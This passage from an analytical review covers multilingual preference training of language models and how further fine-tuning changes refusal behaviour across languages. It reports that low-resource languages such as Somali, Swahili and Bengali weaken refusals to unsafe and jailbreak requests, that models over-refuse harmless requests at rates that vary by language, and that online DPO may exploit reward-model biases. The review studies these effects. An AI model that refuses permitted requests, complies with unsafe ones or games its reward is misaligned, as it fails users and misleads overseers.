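(R(y_w) − c) − (R(y_l) − c) = R(y_w) − R(y_l)

The reward model therefore only has to rank answers correctly within each language. For EuroLLM, the offset between languages was small anyway, because the average rewards in the seven languages differed by at most 0.9 points, while the standard deviation within a language was about 6.

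Errors that affect the two answers differently don't cancel, but the selection rule makes them less dangerous. Suppose that half of the variance in the rewards for one prompt is noise. If Zhang and colleagues had paired two random answers, the worse one would have been marked as chosen about 25 per cent of the time. But with normally distributed rewards, the best of 64 answers lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the rejected answer lies 2 below it. With such a wide gap, the order would be wrong in only about one pair in 1,000. (This assumes independent errors. A reward model that consistently prefers some bad feature, such as excessive length, would still mislead the training.)

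Zhang and colleagues present a comparison of English and translated prompts as their most direct evidence for this account. They ran DPO on EuroLLM with preference pairs in English alone, then with pairs in the language of the test. The English pairs raised the average in the other six languages by 0.4 points, and the pairs in the test language raised it by 0.9. Again, the difference depends on Italian. Without it, the English pairs raised the average by 0.6 points and the pairs in the test language by 0.3. These results are stronger evidence for the transfer of preferences from English to related European languages than for a benefit from translating the prompts.

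Translation noise can't explain all of the forgetting under SFT either. When a model trains on its own best answers, only the prompts are translations. Trained this way, EuroLLM lost 0.8 points instead of 3.1, as one would expect if bad target answers had caused most of the damage. But Tiny Aya lost even more with its own answers than with the translated ones. The learning rate may explain part of the forgetting, since it was 40 times higher for SFT (2 × 10⁻⁴) than for DPO (5 × 10⁻⁶). Zhang and colleagues chose these rates after a search, but they don't report SFT at a rate close to DPO's, so their results don't show how much of the forgetting comes from the method itself.

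Another experiment kept the training settings fixed and changed which model wrote the answers. EuroLLM lost 0.8 points after single-language SFT on its own best answers and 4.7 after SFT on Tiny Aya's. DPO was much less sensitive to this change, with an average gain of 0.7 points from EuroLLM's own pairs and 0.1 from Tiny Aya's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on-policy data matter more than answer quality. But Tiny Aya is a smaller and weaker model, so its answers were also of lower quality.

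Pooled training requires the reward model to do more than rank answers within one language. The paper's appendix shows that a pair could combine a chosen answer in one language with a rejected answer in another. In the main experiment, the prompt was in the language of the chosen answer, so these pairs also taught the model to reply in the user's language. When the prompt was in the language of the rejected answer, scores fell in six of seven languages, by as much as 4.7 points in French. The language of the chosen answer is therefore clearly the better choice for the prompt, although the score for Italian, which had three tests, rose by 7.3 points when the other language was used.

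Zhang and colleagues also tried online DPO in Danish, sampling new answers during training. The score stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model's, while DPO on fixed pairs gained about 0.6. They suggest that the model trained online learned to exploit the reward model's biases. The comparison is not quite even, because online DPO had only 16 answers to choose from instead of 64.

### When the model barely knows the language

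DPO's good results in *CROCO* come mostly from languages that the starting models handled well. In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested languages with a wider range of resources: Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. They trained Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, which are the names of base models, although the paper never states whether it used base or instruction-tuned versions.

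They took 3,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and had a GPT-5 model translate each pair into every language. Each training run used English and one other language. The baseline, SFT+DPO, added an SFT term for the chosen answer to the DPO loss and compared answers only within a language. Their own method, cross-lingual ranking preference optimisation (CRPO), compares four answers to the same request, in this order:

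1. the chosen answer in the target language
2. the chosen answer in English
3. the rejected answer in the target language
4. the rejected answer in English

A good English answer thus ranks above a bad answer in the right language. The loss is

L = (1 − α) · SFT loss + α · Σ Δᵢⱼ ln(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The sum covers all pairs in which answer i should rank above answer j, and s is DPO's implicit reward. With only two answers and Δ = 1, the second term would be the ordinary DPO loss. Lee and colleagues set α to 0.2, so the SFT term has most of the weight.

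The weight Δ depends on how much better one answer should be and how far apart the two currently rank:

Δᵢⱼ = |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| · |1/log₂(1 + k) − 1/log₂(2 + k)|

Here k is the number of places between the two answers in the model's current ranking, and G is 9, 7, 5 and 4 for the four answers in the list. Lee and colleagues chose these values to make quality count for more than language. The gap in G is 4 between the two target-language answers and 2 between the two good answers. But once the model has learned the intended order, the two good answers are one place apart, which gives the pair a weight of 2 × 0.37 = 0.74, while the two target-language answers are two places apart, which gives a weight of 4 × 0.13 = 0.52. The loss then puts more weight on language than the chosen values suggest.

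The table shows length-controlled win rates on a translated AlpacaEval. The baseline is the same model after SFT alone, so a score below 50 means preference optimisation made the answers worse.

| Model and method | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, SFT+DPO | 57.8 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 38.6 | 34.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, CRPO | 64.2 | 63.8 | 63.0 | 44.1 | 37.5 |
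| Llama-3-8B, SFT+DPO | 60.2 | 59.2 | 65.0 | 46.2 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, CRPO | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B, SFT+DPO | 55.7 | 56.0 | 51.5 | 28.0 | 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B, CRPO | 62.8 | 66.8 | 62.9 | 50.8 | 48.7 |

SFT+DPO improved all three models in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean and made all three worse in Swahili and Bengali. CRPO did better than SFT+DPO in every case, but Llama-2 was still worse than its SFT version in Swahili and Bengali, and Mistral was slightly worse than its SFT version in Bengali.

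The English results from the same runs suggest that the language itself determined whether preference optimisation helped. After SFT+DPO on English and Bengali pairs, Llama-3 won 57.0 per cent of comparisons in English and 34.8 per cent in Bengali, even though the model, loss and training run were the same and the Bengali pairs were translations of the English ones.

Lee and colleagues attribute the losses to unstable training when a model has too little grounding in the language. This fits the behaviour of DPO in English when it starts from a raw base model and suppresses bad answers without teaching the model to write good ones. On held-out pairs, SFT+DPO widened the reward gap but left the log-probability of the chosen answers close to its level after SFT, whereas CRPO raised both the gap and the log-probability.

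When a model is weak in a language, training it to answer in that language may help more than ranking answers carefully. Lee and colleagues tested a ranking for Llama-3 that placed even a bad answer in the target language above a good one in English. This lowered the win rate slightly in Chinese, Indonesian, Korean and Bengali, but raised it from 61.8 to 67.4 in Swahili. A model that often answers in English by mistake gains a lot from learning not to, and the judge penalised answers in the wrong language.

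These results depend heavily on one judge, a GPT-5 model, including in Swahili and Bengali. They also don't show how much the models forgot. On the Korean version of Belebele, a reading test, Llama-3 scored 68.7 after CRPO and 57.6 after SFT+DPO, but the paper gives no score from before preference optimisation to compare these with.

### Changing the loss, the answer language or the starting weights

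Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, changed the DPO loss to make it less sensitive to doubtful pairs. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used 800 translations from English into eight languages. In each pair, the rejected answer is a machine translation and the chosen one is a human correction of it. Their loss drops the reference model and adds a ratio of log-probabilities:

L = −ln σ( β(ln π(y_w|x) − ln π(y_l|x)) + α · ln π(y_w|x) / ln π(y_l|x) )

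The average MT-Bench score over seven languages was 7.03 before training, 7.09 after DPO and 7.40 after CAPO. The largest gain over the starting model was in Chinese, from 6.55 to 7.62, while German fell from 7.43 to 7.07. With 80 questions per language, differences of a few tenths in one language mean little.

Pokharel and colleagues' explanation for the gain is doubtful. They say the ratio grows when the model clearly prefers the chosen answer, but log-probabilities are negative, so the ratio in the printed formula shrinks. It is 0.8 when the chosen answer has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −50, and 1.25 when the values are reversed. When the two log-probabilities are similar, the ratio is close to 1, so with their setting of α = 2, the term mostly adds a constant 2 inside σ. This lowers the loss and makes every update smaller from the start, which could explain the smoother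 training even if the term doesn't measure confidence.

Guo and colleagues changed the language of the answers instead. Their method, language-routed policy optimisation (LRPO), modifies GRPO, which normally samples several answers to each question in the question's language. LRPO samples some of those answers in other languages. In one example, a Japanese question asks which city has Ferragamo's main store. The model answered Rome in Japanese and English, but correctly answered Florence in French. The French response gives GRPO a correct answer to reinforce in a group that would otherwise be entirely wrong.

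The reward is the answer's similarity in meaning to a reference answer, corrected because some language pairs tend to score lower than others. An answer in any language other than the assigned one gets zero reward. A small component called the router keeps a running score of how well each language has worked for each topic and region, and samples the more successful languages more often.

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | LRPO |
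|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 21.4 | 22.2 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 28.6 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 45.8 | 46.7 | 46.9 |

LRPO clearly beat GRPO only on Qwen, and even there the advantage depended on a short round of SFT that taught the model to answer in an assigned language. Without that SFT, LRPO averaged 30.44 over five multilingual benchmarks and GRPO averaged 30.42. The learned router also added little over a fixed mixture with three quarters of the answers in English, which averaged 31.9 after the same SFT. Letting the model answer in several languages therefore seems useful, but only once it can follow an instruction about which language to use.

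Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, looked for better weights from which to start training in a new language. Ordinary pooled training minimises the average loss over all the languages. Their method minimises the loss that would remain after one further step of training in each language:

L_M(ω) = E_τ [ L(ω − α∇L(ω; τ); τ) ]

Here ω stands for the weights, τ for a language and α for the step size. The resulting model may be mediocre in every language, but it should improve quickly with a little data. Lin and colleagues applied this method to reward models and to DPO with an SFT model as the reference. They report win-rate improvements of up to 33.4 per cent over standard training with only 100 preference pairs in the new language, and the advantage remained with more than 1,000 pairs. They tested models with 270 million and 7 billion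 parameters. They also prove that the method converges, but the proof assumes reward functions and policies far simpler than a neural network.

### Which starting models the studies used

The table adds two earlier studies that applied DPO in a language other than English.

| Study | Starting model | Method | Training languages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Instruct (EuroLLM 9B, Tiny Aya 3B) | SFT; DPO on own answers | English, six other European languages; four lower-resource languages separately | DPO caused little or no forgetting; SFT mostly caused a lot |
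| Lee and colleagues | Base, judging by the model names | SFT+DPO; CRPO | English with Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili or Bengali | SFT+DPO did worse than SFT in Swahili and Bengali; CRPO reduced or reversed the loss |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Instruct (Llama 3.1 8B) | DPO; CAPO | Translation from English into eight languages | MT-Bench: 7.09 for DPO, 7.40 for CAPO |
| Guo and colleagues | Instruct (Llama, Qwen and Gemma) | GRPO; LRPO | 14 languages | LRPO ahead by 0.1 to 1.7 points |
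| Lin and colleagues | After SFT, for the DPO version | Meta-learned reward models and DPO | Several, then 100 pairs in a new one | Win rate up by as much as 33.4 per cent |
| Zosa and colleagues | Base (Poro 34B), then SFT | DPO | English, Finnish or both | Small gains in Finnish with each |
| Corral and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct; Basque-adapted base, then SFT | DPO | Basque | Correct answers per 100: 6 → 2 for the instruct model, 23 → 30 for the adapted base |

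None of these studies crosses starting model, method and language. Corral and colleagues come closest for preference optimisation, but their two models also differ in whether they had learned Basque, and the changes are small enough to be due to chance. Sainz and colleagues crossed starting models with kinds of training data and tested the resulting models in three languages, but used only SFT and continued pretraining.

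Comparing separate studies does not fill the gap. DPO helped in Irish, Maltese and Welsh when Zhang and colleagues started from an instruct model, and it hurt in Swahili and Bengali when Lee and colleagues apparently started from base models. The starting model might explain the difference, but the studies also differed in their languages, judges and sources of answers. Zhang and colleagues used the model's own answers, while Lee and colleagues used translations of other models' answers. The model's ability in the language seems at least as important as whether it is an instruct model, since the same Llama-3 run improved results in English and worsened them in Bengali.

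EuroLLM 9B would be a good model for the missing experiment because both its base and instruct versions are public. A team could train both versions with SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO, in each of English, Danish and Maltese. That would take 18 training runs with a shared set of preference pairs, and another 12 to repeat the DPO runs on each model's own answers. The compute needed would not be prohibitive, since all the experiments in *CROCO* took about 8,000 GPU-hours.

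## Safety behaviour after further training, language by language

Post-training also teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. Further training can weaken that behaviour even when none of the new data concern safety. Researchers measure it with two error rates:

violation rate = unsafe requests the model answers / all unsafe requests

false refusal rate = safe requests the model declines / all safe requests

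A comparison needs both the violation rate and the false refusal rate, because a model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero but is useless. Some papers call the violation rate the attack success rate or the compliance rate, and some call false refusal "over-refusal". A model that replies with nonsense can score zero on both measures, so low rates are weak evidence of safe behaviour in a language the model barely understands.

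An instruct model has already learned to refuse, and may still refuse in a language it learns later, whereas a base model has yet to learn this. But a refusal depends heavily on its first few words, the part of an answer that SFT often changes most. Nearly all harmless examples begin by answering the request, so training on them makes openings such as "I can't" less likely, which is probably one reason such training can make a model less safe.

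*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, cites experiments in which teaching an aligned model a new language caused a loss of safety behaviour. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss as forgetting and reports it for Llama 2 and Mistral after training on mathematics, sentiment classification and code. However, its footnote for Llama 2 links to the base model, which had no safety training to forget.

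### The Basque models

Sainz and colleagues tested whether their models still refused unsafe requests after being adapted to Basque. They wrote 50 requests in Basque, some clearly unsafe and others safe but similar in appearance, and translated them into English. Three people judged the answers. The team also ran BBQ, a multiple-choice test for stereotyped answers, on which higher accuracy means less bias. They had trained both adapted 8B models on the same Basque text and English instructions.

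| Model | Violations, Basque (%) | Violations, English (%) | BBQ, Basque | BBQ, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, base start, adapted | 44 | 20 | 51.7 | 72.4 |
| 8B, instruct start, adapted | 24 | 16 | 70.8 | 87.1 |
| 8B Instruct, unadapted | 8 | 4 | 71.0 | 87.7 |
| 70B, instruct start, adapted | 4 | 4 | 85.3 | 94.4 |
| 70B Instruct, unadapted | 20 | 8 | 84.9 | 95.3 |

The only false refusals came from the model from the base start, which refused 4 per cent of safe requests in English. Every rate is a multiple of 4, which implies 25 unsafe and 25 safe requests. A model that wrongly refused 10 per cent of safe requests would have a 7 per cent chance of refusing none of 25.

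The Basque violation rates of 44 and 24 per cent correspond to 11 and 6 answers out of 25. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 27 to 63 per cent and from 12 to 43 per cent. If the two models were equally safe, a gap of at least five answers would appear about 23 per cent of the time. This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent. Comparing the models request by request could be more decisive, but the published totals don't allow it. The annotators agreed on 97 per cent of the answers to unsafe requests, so the main problem is the small number of requests.

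In English, the two models differ by one answer, 5 against 4. The base model was trained on answers sampled from Llama 3.1 Instruct and may have learned from them to refuse in English. If the larger gap in Basque is real, this refusal behaviour carried over to Basque less well than the instruct model's.

The bias results favour starting from the instruct model more clearly, by 19 points in Basque and 15 in English. Adaptation barely changed the instruct model's bias scores. Some of the gap may come from reading ability, since the model adapted from instruct also led by 7 points on the Basque version of Belebele, a reading comprehension test.

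The unadapted 8B instruct model had the lowest Basque violation rate of the three 8B models, at 8 per cent. Sainz and colleagues attribute this to poor comprehension, which led it to give incoherent but harmless answers, and its last place in their arena fits that explanation. Poor comprehension also means that the rise from 8 to 24 per cent doesn't measure lost safety alone, because a model that learns Basque also becomes able to give harmful answers in Basque. The English rise, from 1 answer to 4, doesn't have this problem but is too small to be conclusive. At 70B, adaptation lowered Basque violations from 5 answers to 1.

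### What counts as a refusal

In other tests, by contrast, models appear much less safe in languages they know poorly. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 unsafe requests in English but only 7 in Somali. Gemma-2-9B refused all 100 in English and 60 in Somali.

Part of the contrast with Basque comes from the scoring. An incoherent answer counts against a model on *SomaliBench Eval*, which counts refusals, but not on the Basque test by Sainz and colleagues, which counted violations. A model that often answers incoherently could therefore look dangerous on the first test and safe on the second. A third category for irrelevant or unreadable answers would make such results comparable.

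The gap is smaller in tests on better-supported languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human judgements, found that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English and that results were weakest for jailbreaks. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared 14 models on English requests and on a full set in four languages, with 1 as the safest score. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both. Llama 3 8B scored 0.61 in English and 0.53 on the full set, a quarter of which is English, so it averaged about 0.50 in the other three languages. Small open models, which outsiders are most likely to train further, can therefore have weaker refusals outside English even before that training.

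### Harmless training in nine languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, studied how fine-tuning on harmless data affects the safety of instruct models. They generated 1,000 English examples, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then used LoRA to fine-tune six instruct models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on one language at a time, with three runs for each combination of model and language.

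The safety test, SORRY-Bench, contains 440 unsafe requests on 44 topics. Native speakers corrected the translated requests. The team tested each model in English and in its training language, translated the answers back into English, and had a specialised model judge whether each one complied. The table shows the percentage of unsafe requests answered before and after one pass of training, for the smallest model in each family.

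| Model | Training language | Tested in English | Tested in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
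| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

Training on Hindi data made Llama answer more unsafe requests in English and fewer in Hindi. The larger Gemma 3 4B shows most clearly why testing only in English is not enough. Training in English hardly changed its English results, and training in other languages mostly made it answer fewer unsafe requests in English, but after training in Portuguese it answered four times as many unsafe requests in Portuguese as before.

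In two thirds of cases, compliance in the training language rose by a larger factor than English compliance did after English training. Low starting rates inflate these factors. For Gemma 3 1B, Portuguese compliance rose by a factor of 3.4 and English compliance by a factor of 2.2, but the increases in percentage points were closer, at 43 and 35. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that some models were also becoming more capable in the training language, which also complicates the Basque results.

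A fall in unsafe compliance isn't necessarily an improvement. Qwen3 0.6B complied with fewer unsafe requests, but it also answered fewer harmless ones, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that its general quality was collapsing. In other models, general ability didn't reliably predict safety. Scores on a short version of MMLU rose along with unsafe compliance in some models, but fell in Llama 3.2 1B as unsafe compliance rose.

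The strength of training affected compliance. When LoRA's multiplier was cut from 8 to 2, English compliance for Gemma 3 1B reached 37 to 45 per cent instead of 66 to 77. The paper describes the drift under this milder setting as significant for every model, but compliance for Llama 3.2 1B trained on English rose only from 34.5 to 35.0 per cent. Milder training on English and Hindi data raised English compliance in Llama 3.1 8B and lowered compliance in Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

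To look for a cause, Hawkins and colleagues measured how each model separates unsafe from harmless requests internally:

v = mean internal state for unsafe requests − mean internal state for harmless requests

The change in v measures how far training moved that separation. English training moved it furthest in five of the six models, yet often left compliance close to its starting level. Across training languages, smaller shifts went with more compliance in both Llama models and with more refusals in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. Each pattern is based on only nine training languages. Even so, the size of the shift would be a poor warning sign, because the same shift would predict more compliance in one model family and less in another.

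Data quality is a further complication for the smaller languages. Reviewers found 17 per cent of the sampled Irish training examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2 per cent in any other language. Only 74 per cent of the Irish and Tagalog answers they checked kept their meaning when translated back into English.

All six starting models were already instruction-tuned, although the paper calls them "base" models. The experiment therefore shows how instruction-tuned models can become less likely to refuse requests after further training, but not whether starting from a base model would produce a safer model.

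### Refusals from a prompt

A base model can also refuse without training if the prompt shows it how. URIAL's three examples include one that demonstrates a safe response. Ponce and Etchegoyhen had GPT-4 rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, the safety of answers to 200 unsafe requests.

| Model and language | Base, bare request | Base with URIAL | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 1.95 | 4.79 | 4.93 |
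| Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish | 2.28 | 3.69 | 4.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, French | 2.14 | 4.88 | 4.85 |
| EuroLLM 9B, English | 2.08 | 4.98 | 5.00 |
| EuroLLM 9B, Spanish | 2.70 | 4.82 | 4.99 |
| EuroLLM 9B, French | 2.18 | 4.95 | 4.99 |
| Latxa 3.1 8B, Basque | 3.13 | 4.39 | 4.56 |

Ponce and Etchegoyhen say that URIAL was slightly safer than instruction tuning in English, scoring 4.98 against 4.96, but 4.98 is again EuroLLM's score alone. URIAL's average across the two models is about 4.88, as the paper states elsewhere, so it was slightly less safe than instruction tuning.

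The prompt still brings most base models close to their instruct versions, which suggests that refusing, like laying out an answer, takes little training. The prompt is less dependable, though. Llama's Spanish score was more than a point below its English one, and rose to 4.85 only when the prompt contained 12 examples.

An instruct label doesn't guarantee refusals either. EuroLLM 1.7B Instruct scored 1.63 in English, lower than the 2.88 its base model scored when given a bare request. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suspect that the lack of preference training caused the low score, but EuroLLM 9B Instruct had none either and scored 5.00. The small base model's score may be too high, because more than a third of its answers either ran on endlessly or contained stray code, and such answers are often harmless.

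### Preference training for safety

Preference training can restore some of the missing refusals. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, machine-translated 100 English preference pairs about safety into six languages, giving 700 pairs in all. They trained instruct models on these pairs with SFT, DPO, several related methods and a new method of their own.

The new method, multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO), starts from the difference in average log-probability per token between the safe and the unsafe answer:

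G = a_safe − a_unsafe

For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, G was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. The average token of the safe answer was thus about 4.9 times as probable as that of the unsafe answer in English, but only 1.05 times as probable in Swahili. On the same 100 requests, the violation rate was 9 per cent in English and 57 per cent in Swahili. MPO trains the other languages towards the English gap:

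L = (β · G_target − G_English)² + ‖h − h_ref‖²

MPO's first term is smallest when the gap between safe and unsafe answers in the target language equals G_English / β, where G_English is the starting model's gap in English and stays fixed. DPO instead rewards an ever wider gap. MPO's second term keeps the model's internal state h for English requests close to its original value. The method needs a starting model that already strongly prefers safe answers in English, and a raw base model would presumably have little such preference.

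The next table shows violation rates for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MultiJail, a set of unsafe requests in several languages.

| Training | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 20.3 | 52.4 | 16.8 | 49.5 | 37.8 |
| SFT | 12.7 | 9.8 | 31.4 | 8.6 | 31.8 | 39.4 |
| DPO | 6.4 | 3.2 | 15.9 | 2.5 | 22.9 | 37.1 |
| ORPO | 9.5 | 2.9 | 15.2 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 21.3 |
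| MPO | 2.2 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 10.8 |

On MultiJail, DPO removed most violations in Chinese, Korean and Arabic but almost none in Swahili. It cut the Swahili rate from 48.6 to 18.2 per cent on a second test, so it can reduce violations in that language. Gemma 2 9B started much safer, with an average violation rate of 11.0 per cent on MultiJail. DPO lowered that average only slightly, to 10.6, and MPO lowered it to 6.8.

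Zhao and colleagues counted only meaningful refusals as successes, so some of the improvement may come from replacing irrelevant answers with clear refusals. General ability did not decline, and Llama's average MT-Bench score in languages other than English rose from 4.81 to 4.92.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026), a later paper by another team, found smaller benefits from MPO. Across eight languages with 313 requests each, MPO reduced the number of unsafe answers from Llama-3.2-1B from 708 to 489. The number fell from 61 to 22 in Chinese but only from 179 to 152 in Bengali, and it rose from 109 to 135 in Hebrew. The paper's own method, which edits selected weights without training, reduced the total to 439 but also slightly increased the number in Hebrew.

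*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that English-only safety training does not ensure safety in other languages, and that refusals transfer better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. It also reports that forcing a small Llama model to reply in the user's language could make it less safe. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), safety training in high-resource languages alone left Qwen3-8B with a violation rate of 23.4 per cent on MultiJail, well above the rate with the paper's full method.

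Training a model simply to imitate refusals can make it less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* reports this effect in three instruct models trained with LoRA on the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, with about 28,000 multilingual requests.

A model that refuses more often can also refuse more harmless requests. *Who Bridges Safety?* reports that its method kept these false refusals about as rare as in the starting model, but their rate varies by language even without new training. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that Llama 2 models generally refused more harmless requests in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French.

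Translated tests may miss some of this variation. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) replaced details in translated unsafe requests with local ones. This raised violations for Apertus-8B in every language shown but lowered them in most languages for the other models, so a translated safety test can understate or overstate violations.
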